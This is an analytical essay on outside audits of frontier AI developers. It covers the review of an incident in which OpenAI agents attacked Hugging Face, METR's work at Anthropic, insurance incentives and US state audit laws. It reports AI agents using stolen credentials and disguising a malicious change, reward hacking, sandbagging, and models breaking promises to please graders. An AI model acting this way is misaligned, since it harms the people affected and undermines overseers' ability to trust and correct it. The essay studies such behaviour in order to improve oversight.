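OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. According to MINT Research, the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose during training and how to address it. OpenAI studied that itself and found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the behaviour "was subsequently reinforced". The outside reviewers could therefore check what the agents did, but the public has to rely on OpenAI for much of the explanation.

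The scope also excluded the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, the quality of OpenAI's investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

METR had published its own standard for such investigations on 28 July, the day before the first visit. As The Decoder, a technology news site, reports, METR wanted investigators to be able to:

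- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- read complete transcripts or reconstruct the incident
- interview staff
- search the training data for similar incidents.

OpenAI provided interviews and a large set of transcripts. It said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident and closed it to research. The training data was outside the investigation's scope. By METR's own standard, the investigation was partial.

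OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to the conclusions.

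The company also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. To their credit, they admit in a footnote that they worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry affected some of their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but the admission is unusually direct evidence that the need for future cooperation can influence a review.

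OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. OpenAI also hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings and suggest changes to its technology and procedures. Michael Chen, an AI science adviser to California's emergency services office, still wanted a "third-party deep dive" into what had gone wrong in training.

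### Using AI to read the evidence

People could not have read all the transcripts. Many ran to several million tokens. A transcript of only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which often managed teams of other agents. This required a lot of practical help from OpenAI, the company under investigation. OpenAI raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, and had to switch off safety filters that interfered with the analysis of hacking. The work used about $400,000 of free credits.

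The AI agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often confusing and made the important findings hard to find.

More subtly, the AI agents reading the transcripts tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave it a harmless-looking description. The AI agent that summarised the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI agent to check the summary, it suggested that the summary might have made the incident sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board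 had approved the change.

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for this analysis, and copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents they were investigating. They saw no specific sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. Using another company's model would have reduced this concern, but OpenAI might then have had to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. Running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided that, though the model might have been less capable.

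In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) measured how well models detect misbehaviour by comparing their verdicts on agent transcripts with existing labels from METR's human reviewers. With the threshold set so that 5% of innocent transcripts would trigger a false alarm, the best models caught nearly all cases of *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats on its task, and about 80% of cases of sandbagging. Two of Anthropic's newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the work.

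Even a 5% false alarm rate can create a lot of work. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. A model with that false alarm rate and an 80% detection rate would catch 80 cases and miss 20, but it would also wrongly flag 495 transcripts, so only about one flagged transcript in seven would be a real case. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI can be very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but does not look suitable when auditors must catch nearly every case.

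The test was probably easier than a real audit in one respect, because the sandbagging examples typically came from models that had been told to sabotage a task, with the instruction then edited out of the transcript. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might be harder to catch. The Hugging Face investigators also gave AI a harder task than sorting transcripts into good and bad. It had to work out what hundreds of agents were trying to do and which events mattered. A detection score is weak evidence of how well a model does that.

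The investigators still preferred flawed AI help to none, because they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without it. People could make such work more trustworthy by checking a random sample of the AI's conclusions and publishing the error rate. The investigators tried to spot-check the results, but found even individual messages hard to interpret without a lot of context.

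### Amodei's proposal to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies so that others could verify the slowdown. Outsiders can't measure a company's pace from its public products alone, because the company may have much better models in-house.

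Amodei said evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Krywko reports that Anthropic would keep the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not redact findings just because they were unfavourable.

The idea quickly gained support. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of 18 September cites posts by Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier companies committed to giving evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, and some later published principles for outside assessments. Apollo welcomed these steps but warned that they could achieve little if evaluators lacked resources or their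 findings had little influence on the companies' decisions.

The Hugging Face attack is a good argument for embedding evaluators. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, less than two weeks before copies of that model began using the message board. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a pre-release evaluation would not normally have covered it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this because it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, but the facts support the conclusion.

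#### Would embedded evaluators stay independent?

Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that Amodei was "extremely naive" about what the job requires. Chiodo and Lilian Edwards fear cultural capture, in which evaluators become too friendly with the staff to criticise them.

The objection is serious, but visiting evaluators face pressure too. The investigators at OpenAI spent only six days there and still worried whether companies would invite outsiders again. An embedded evaluator with a guaranteed term and secure funding might worry less about being invited back, though probably more about friendships with staff. Companies could limit both problems by rotating evaluators and bringing in several organisations. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to let evaluators publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's own staff, which would help readers notice if one evaluator had become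 unusually friendly to the company.

Redaction is harder to solve. Some is necessary, since an evaluator should not publish instructions for stealing a model's weights. Chiodo therefore goes too far in saying that a company which reserves the right to withhold information in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards makes a better point, that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Almost everything about how Anthropic trains its models is proprietary. If the company alone decides what counts as proprietary, it can obey Amodei's rule and still remove the evidence behind an unfavourable finding.

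Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create any meaningful oversight. That depends partly on who can see the redacted material. Brundage and colleagues want the company's board, and in some cases regulators, to receive the full audit report. A neutral referee could also settle disputes about what is really a trade secret. Neither measure would give the public the evidence, but the company would no longer make the final decision about what outsiders could see.

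### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR was already at work inside Anthropic when Amodei published his essay. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff studied whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, mostly for data analysis.

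Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as calling the access "unprecedented". The access included data on several stages of training, computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. But the team did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or to the unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

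METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results. The estimate varied a lot with the method.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
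| Growth in AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The lowest of these figures would mean almost no change, and the highest would mean that progress had nearly tripled. METR gives two possible reasons for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

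METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but considered this very uncertain and thought that other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the result without some of these qualifications, saying that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim was about tasks with clear instructions and answers, and Lorica notes that it is unclear how well the result applies to messier work.

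#### Most of the best evidence was secret

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how Anthropic had sped up its research could help rivals do the same.

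METR's contract let it disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether it supports the conclusion. METR says that much of the secret evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything would have let other experts try, though it might not have settled the question.

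Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. Elected officials could then see the evidence without exposing it to competitors, as long as they kept it confidential.

These redactions were much heavier than OpenAI's in August, probably in part because the subject was more sensitive. OpenAI let outsiders study what some agents had done during a few days in July, while Anthropic let them study how it makes better models, which is among its most valuable secrets. If this pattern continues, the public may see the least evidence from the most in-depth reviews.

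#### The August report

METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, using a private version the company had shared. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But they think the company may already have crossed its early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research.

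Anthropic worded its public and private reports differently. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the public report put the speed-up from AI at less than double. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

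The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the omission, which makes this one of the clearest benefits of outside access so far. Anthropic allowed METR to publish the criticism, as Amodei's rule on unfavourable findings would require.

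Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' assessment. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, she writes that Anthropic seems to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The company said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It did not credit METR's review, so it may have reached the same conclusion independently.

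One weakness of the assessment was that an evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during the work. METR disclosed this, and Bak-Coleman criticised it. METR's unfavourable conclusion about the August report makes it harder to argue that the team just told Anthropic what it wanted to hear, but a stricter rule would have removed that evaluator from the project.

### Access at other developers

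OpenAI has allowed several other kinds of testing. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in 2025, as METR (2025) describes in its November progress report. In a July 2026 paper, Apollo Research studied unfinished versions of an OpenAI o3 model from a training run without safety training. After the versions were trained further on invented documents, Apollo gave them a scenario in which they could please the grader by breaking a promise, against the developer's wishes. A late version did so 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one, MINT Research reports. Outsiders who tested only the final version could not have seen that change. Apollo's study suggests that OpenAI could let outsiders examine other training runs too, including the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

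AVERI's August pilot at Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite protected the evaluators' questions better than the reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI did, but its report was confidential, so the public learned nothing about the model from it. Brundage said AVERI took no compensation for the work.

Musk's support for embedded evaluators suggests that xAI might let outside reviewers in, but endorsing the idea is much easier than giving a critic access to the company's records. None of the five executives cited in the Forum's letter runs Meta or a Chinese developer. According to Brundage and colleagues, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers all lagged behind OpenAI and Anthropic in outside testing at the end of 2025.

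### How close did the reviews come to AAL-2?

Brundage and colleagues themselves placed METR's 2025 sabotage review at AAL-1. The other grades in the table are an interpretation of their criteria.

| Review | Closest level | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sabotage report, October 2025 | AAL-1 | Checked one argument about particular models; depended on the company's honesty |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | AAL-1 at most | Outsiders commented on drafts of the company's risk assessment |
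| Anthropic risk reports, early 2026 | AAL-1 | Saw some non-public evidence, but covered only certain risks |
| Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | AAL-1, with some AAL-2 evidence | Raw transcripts and interviews, but only six days and a narrow scope |
| Gemini pilot, August 2026 | AAL-1 at most | Tested one small model's answers in a secure enclave |
| Anthropic research acceleration, November 2026 | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 | Months of access, internal records and interviews, but on one subject |

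METR's assessment of research acceleration came closest to AAL-2. The team worked long enough, relied on a good deal of internal evidence and found a gap between what Anthropic said publicly and privately, which is the kind of problem an AAL-2 audit should detect. But an AAL-2 audit should also include extensive attacks on the company's safeguards and cover more of its risks. METR did not study whether criminals could misuse Claude or whether thieves could steal its weights.

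The assessment may also have been fairly cheap. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is a little over six months of one person's time, which would cost about $245,000 at AVERI's planned cost per employee. That is less than the founding paper's lowest estimate for an AAL-1 audit. METR's actual costs may have been higher, and the figure excludes Anthropic's free tokens and staff time. Still, the estimate suggests that access was a bigger obstacle than money.

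It is still unclear whether the forecast for AAL-2 came true. The forecast covered only whether such audits would be possible by early to mid-2026. None of these reviews met all the criteria, and the one that came closest ran from August to late October. That review shows that several of the hardest parts, including long access to staff and confidential records, were possible soon after the forecast period, but not that an evaluator could have combined them with tests of safeguards and security across a whole company by the middle of the year.

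The requirement for accredited auditors makes it even harder to judge the forecast strictly. When Brundage and colleagues made it, they had only recommended an accreditation programme, and California's deadline for certifying verification organisations is not until 2028. If accreditation is essential, even a team with complete access to Anthropic might have fallen short of AAL-2 in 2026. If it isn't, a company could attempt an AAL-2 audit now by giving METR's team the same access again, adding security specialists, and letting them all attack its safeguards.

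## Could insurers, customers and investors bring audits about?

Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR access voluntarily. In January 2026 Brundage told Kahn that market pressure might push companies into audits even without a law. Businesses could insist on an audit before buying an AI model they would depend on. Insurers could make audits a condition of covering those businesses, or of covering OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Investors could demand audits before putting billions of dollars into a company whose risks they can't see.

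By late 2026 insurers had done the most to bring audits about, but they mostly checked products built on frontier models, not the companies that train those models. There was little public sign that customers or investors had made anyone commission a frontier AI audit.

### Why an insurer might want an audit

Suppose an insurer covers equal numbers of careful and careless businesses that use AI. The careful ones lose an average of $20,000 a year to AI mistakes and the careless ones lose $100,000, but the insurer can't tell them apart, so it has to charge everyone at least $60,000 to break even. Many careful businesses will find this too expensive and leave, which will push the price towards $100,000. Economists call this *adverse selection*. An audit that separated the two groups would let the insurer charge the careful ones a little over $20,000.

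Insurers also worry about *moral hazard*, where people take less care once somebody else pays for their mistakes. Repeated audits would help with this too. Brundage and colleagues add that the price of insurance could become a public signal of how risky a company or model is.

This works only if insurers change their terms in response to an audit. In 2025 and 2026, most preferred to avoid AI risk altogether.

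### The rush to exclude AI

The Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use. Its generative AI exclusion for general liability policies took effect in January 2026. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions that year. By April, state regulators had reportedly approved over 80% of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business might lose its cover merely because someone suing it mentioned AI.

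Insurers that have permission to exclude AI may not use it. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to exercise it. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in *silent cover* as of March 2026, meaning that the policies neither mention nor exclude AI and the insurers haven't charged for the risk.

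Neither silent cover nor a blanket exclusion gives a business any reason to pay for an audit, because silent cover already insures it and a blanket exclusion denies it cover even if the audit is perfect. Many businesses may not know which they have. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies. Hinton adds that many have lost AI cover.

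In a 2025 survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90% wanted cover tailored to generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Survey answers may overstate what buyers would actually pay, but a few specialist insurers have started to sell such policies.

### The AI Underwriting Company's standard

The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), the AVERI donor, comes closest to what Brundage has in mind. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, according to Fortune (2025). It combines a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, with audits against that standard and insurance for agents that pass.

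AIUC-1 has about 50 requirements and is partly modelled on SOC 2, a widely used standard for checking technology companies' security. This description comes from TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive. To get cover, a company must have its AI agent certified, and outside evaluators test the agent every quarter. AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover per customer. Reinsurance News quotes AIUC as saying that the cost and availability of insurance depend directly on the audit results.

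ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named customer of AIUC in February 2026. Its policy covers data leaks, as well as financial losses when an agent makes something up. Other insurers check their customers differently. Munich Re did its own evaluation of a mortgage-screening tool before insuring the tool's performance, and Beazley asks customers how they manage AI. Only AIUC's approach clearly creates work for outside auditors.

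AIUC writes the standard and sells the insurance. This could make it strict, because insurers lose money on bad risks, or lenient, because it won't sell many policies if few agents can meet the standard. Traditional insurers back AIUC's policies, so its incentive to be strict depends partly on how much of each loss it bears itself.

#### Does the pressure reach the developers?

An AIUC-1 audit examines an agent, such as one that answers customers' phone calls. It doesn't show whether the company that trained the underlying model protects its weights or has a more dangerous model in-house. ElevenLabs isn't a frontier AI developer in the founding paper's sense, because it specialises in voices.

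Insurers could still put indirect pressure on frontier developers by charging less to insure agents built on audited models. Brundage and colleagues hope for this, and cite as an example a standard that AIUC had proposed. But Trout and colleagues, in a report led by AIUC, advise insurers to exclude risks they can't currently insure, such as losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the models. Three suppliers account for over 80% of business use, so one faulty model could lead to thousands of claims at once.

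This is sensible advice for an insurer, but an insurer that won't pay when Claude itself fails has little reason to ask who audited Anthropic, and Brundage and colleagues rely on insurers to ask. A business left with the uninsured risk might ask for an audit itself, if it noticed the exclusion. Brundage and three others from AVERI are among the report's 37 co-authors, though it says co-authors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

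### Insurance for the developers

Frontier developers also buy insurance, and their insurers could demand audits directly. But the possible losses are much larger than the policies cover.

| Amount | What it represents |
|---|---|
| $25 million to $50 million | The highest limits that specialist AI insurers offer one customer |
| Up to $300 million | OpenAI's reported cover for new AI risks in 2025 |
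| $1.5 billion | Anthropic's settlement with authors over copyright |
| Low tens of billions of dollars | The largest catastrophe that Trout and colleagues think private insurers could absorb |
| About $100 billion | Direct damage in their example of a disaster that could cost the US economy several trillion dollars |

Semafor notes that people disagreed about how much insurance OpenAI had, but Anthropic's settlement was five times even the highest figure. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't pay for the whole settlement, and that in its October 2026 filing to go public, the company warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

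An insurer could still demand an audit before selling a $300 million policy. But the less a policy covers, the less a developer loses by going without it. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly both considered setting up a *captive*, an insurer owned by the business it insures. A captive is unlikely to impose strict conditions on its owner, though it may pass some of the risk to outside insurers who could.

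Contracts reduce the pressure further. Except for intellectual property claims, OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months. CSIS says other developers offer similar terms. A hospital that paid $1 million for a model and lost $50 million when the model failed might recover only $1 million from the developer. The developer therefore needs less insurance and has less reason to satisfy an insurer.

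Brundage and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that insurance will most plausibly help with the risks of using AI systems, not with the "fundamentally uncertain" risks of developing frontier models. The development risks include many of the dangers that led them to propose deep audits.

Trout and colleagues suggest that developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear power companies have done. In such a mutual, OpenAI and Anthropic might have to help pay if xAI's model caused a $10 billion accident, so they would have a strong financial reason to want xAI audited. This looks more promising than ordinary insurance, but the most careless developer would have little reason to join voluntarily, except to have other members pay for its accidents.

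### Did cyber insurance make companies more secure?

People in the insurance industry often compare AI with cyber risk. Insurers began excluding hacking and data breaches from ordinary policies, then sold separate cover for them. That market took about 20 years to mature. If cyber insurers had forced their customers to improve security, that would be good evidence for Brundage's claim.

Cyber insurers mostly don't seem to have pushed their customers to improve security. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which concluded that insurers competed on price and on how much they covered. Their security requirements were shallow, and they enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance more attacks.

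CSIS replies that cyber insurers lacked good ways to check their customers' security, and that independent verifiers could provide such checks for AI. (Fathom, an AVERI donor that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, sponsored the CSIS report.) Better checks would help, but they don't address the competition that Schwarcz and Wolff describe. If one AI insurer requires a $1 million audit and a rival only asks customers to fill in a form, many customers will prefer the rival.

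Insurers have done better with physical dangers. They helped found UL in 1894 to deal with electrical fires, and their engineers helped make factories safer. American workplace injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, according to Trout and colleagues. But this came after the law had clarified who was liable and made employers buy insurance, and technology was improving too, so it is more an example of insurers and the law working together than of market pressure alone.

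The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies pay some AI claims, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a dedicated market to develop. That could weaken the case for relying on insurers to bring about audits, because a business that can easily get cover without an audit does not need to buy an audit.

Insurers would also ask for audits only of the harms they cover. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction. If courts treat dependence on chatbots the same way, insurers will have little reason to care whether auditors look for it.

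### Would customers insist?

A large customer can refuse to buy from an AI company that has not been audited. Brundage and colleagues argue that many businesses would welcome a shared audit, because each would otherwise have to investigate the same model itself. If a business is sued over an AI mistake, an audit could also help it show that it took reasonable care in choosing the model.

But customers have few alternatives. CSIS reports that large companies routinely accept contract terms from frontier developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because otherwise they would have to do without frontier AI. A bank that can't get OpenAI to accept liability for its model's mistakes will probably also struggle to make the company open its records to auditors. More competition would help only if at least one good supplier had passed an audit.

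Customers may also settle for a cheap certificate. By some estimates, more than 500 firms in Britain alone sell AI assurance services, and Trout and colleagues say that few if any are accredited by the national accreditation body. A purchasing manager who mainly wants a document to show a court or a boss has no reason to pay for a better audit than either would demand. Such buyers could create a large market for audits without making anyone much safer.

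Governments have more bargaining power than most businesses. Brundage and colleagues want public purchasing rules to state the assurance level of the audit, the risks it must cover and the accreditation auditors need. They also want governments to require frontier developers that sell to them to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. There is still no prominent example of a government or large company refusing to buy a frontier model unless outsiders have audited its developer.

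Such rules would also not cover developers that don't sell to the government, and no customer has much influence over a developer like Safe Superintelligence. Brundage and colleagues concede that it is unclear how much market discipline can achieve without binding rules in a young industry where profits may be years away.

### Would investors insist?

Investors had put about $60 billion into OpenAI and $32 billion into Anthropic by October 2025, according to Semafor. The lack of frontier AI audits had evidently not deterred them.

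Brundage's argument partly concerned AI companies going public. He suggested to Kahn that if a listed AI company hadn't used auditors and an accident lowered its share price, shareholders might sue or the Securities and Exchange Commission might act. Anthropic's filing was an early test of this argument.

Besides the warning about insurance, the filing discloses promises to compensate customers without a fixed limit and rising costs for the insurance that protects directors and executives from lawsuits. Companies often pay more for directors' insurance when they go public, so the rising cost may have little to do with AI safety. The filing's November amendment on AI-accelerated research didn't credit METR's review.

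There is no public sign that shareholders, or the banks underwriting Anthropic's share sale, made an outside safety audit a condition of taking part. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* wanted the filing to say how much of the computing capacity Anthropic needed for 2027 and 2028 was already under contract. The interviewer also asked about models going rogue, but investors can more easily put a value on a delayed data centre than on a small chance of catastrophe.

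The threat of lawsuits might also lead cautious lawyers to recommend more warnings and fewer audits, which is not the effect Brundage expects. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) speculated about how lawyers would describe the danger of ending civilisation in a share offering. A clear warning makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that the company misled them, and it costs much less than an audit. An audit could even help the shareholders' case if it showed that executives knew about a problem and kept quiet.

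According to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, Anthropic had delayed training its next model by the end of November and was asking for mandatory checks on AI. A developer that submits to checks has a commercial interest in its rivals doing the same, and it would have less need for a law if it expected its rivals' insurers, customers and shareholders to require them.

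## Which laws require audits, and against what standard?

By early December 2026, Illinois was the only US state with a law requiring frontier AI developers to hire outside auditors, and the first audits aren't due until 2028. California had started to regulate auditors without requiring anyone to use them. A bill in Congress would replace the Illinois requirement with a national one.

In Illinois, auditors will mainly check whether a company has followed the safety policy it wrote itself. A company that wrote strict rules and broke one could therefore get a worse report than a company that promised almost nothing.

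### Laws that require disclosure

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including their approach to outside assessment. In the report they publish with each new model, they must also state how far they involved outside evaluators, so a developer that hardly used any could apparently comply by disclosing that.

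Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act required audits, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the changes align the law with California's and let New York's Department of Financial Services write further rules. The department could use this power to require fuller disclosure, but it would have a harder time justifying mandatory audits because the legislature dropped them.

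The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on paper, because companies that sign it agree to bring in independent evaluators. But signing is voluntary, and Meta has refused. Signatories are also excused if they can't find qualified evaluators or if a new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. The evaluators test models, so a company could comply fully with the code without an audit of the whole company.

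Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Californian, New York and European rules as mostly requiring developers to assess their own risks and disclose what they find. In January, Brundage and colleagues also found that neither state's law covered social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind, after California's and New York's, and the first to require an annual audit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

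The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how it secures unreleased model weights and how it manages risks from models that only its staff use. An auditor must then report whether the company has substantially complied with this part of the act, describe any major departures, and assess the company's internal controls. The lead auditor must sign the results.

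The audit firm must show that it is competent, including by having employed or hired people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. The company may pay its auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't mention stakes in the auditor held by the company's competitors. If Anthropic still owned part of Goodfire, for example, it couldn't hire Goodfire as its auditor, but OpenAI could.

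The act entitles auditors to all "materials" they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of the company's public documents, but it doesn't expressly entitle them to interview staff or test models. A company could argue that documents are enough, and an auditor who accepted this would have less access than the founding paper expects at AAL-2. The company can also require auditors to read the material on its premises and take no copies.

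The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions. The act has no procedure for challenging them.

#### Which dangers count?

Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping human control. If a chatbot worsened psychosis in 200 users through separate conversations, the harm probably wouldn't count.

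The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. A company must report the theft of its model weights, or the loss of control of a model, only if it leads to death or injury. If a thief copied the weights of Northfell, the invented company with a secret internal model, the theft alone would not trigger a report. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might still have qualified under a separate clause, which covers models that deceive their developer in ways that greatly increase catastrophic risk.

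#### The penalties

A developer that skips its audit, or breaks its own framework, faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs at least $1 million, so skipping the first audit could be cheaper than paying for a thorough one. The publicity would deter most companies more than the fine. However, the act doesn't specify an assurance level, so buying a cheap audit is a safer way to save money than skipping the audit.

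The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. They deserve credit for that, but the law requires relatively little of companies that already publish safety frameworks and let outsiders study some confidential evidence. An audit would be a bigger change for a rival with less experience of outside testing.

### California and Virginia

In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (October 2026), the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, credited Illinois, California and Virginia with preparing the way for audits. The coalition had helped with the wording in Illinois and testified for the Californian bills, so it had some reason to present the year as a success. The states' four measures differ greatly in strength.

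| Measure | Approved | What happens next | Must a developer hire an auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | Annual audits from 1 January 2028 | Yes, if it is large |
| California SB 813 | 9 September 2026 | Rules for approving verification organisations due by 1 January 2028 | No |
| California AB 1405 | 9 September 2026 | Register of auditors due by 1 January 2029 | No |
| Virginia HB 797 | 8 April 2026 | Study due by 1 November 2026 | No |

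SB 813 creates an official status for *independent verification organisations*, auditors that a state agency recognises as experts in assessing AI risk. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers don't have to use these organisations or undergo an audit. The 2028 deadline is for the agency to develop its criteria and application rules, so the first approvals could come later.

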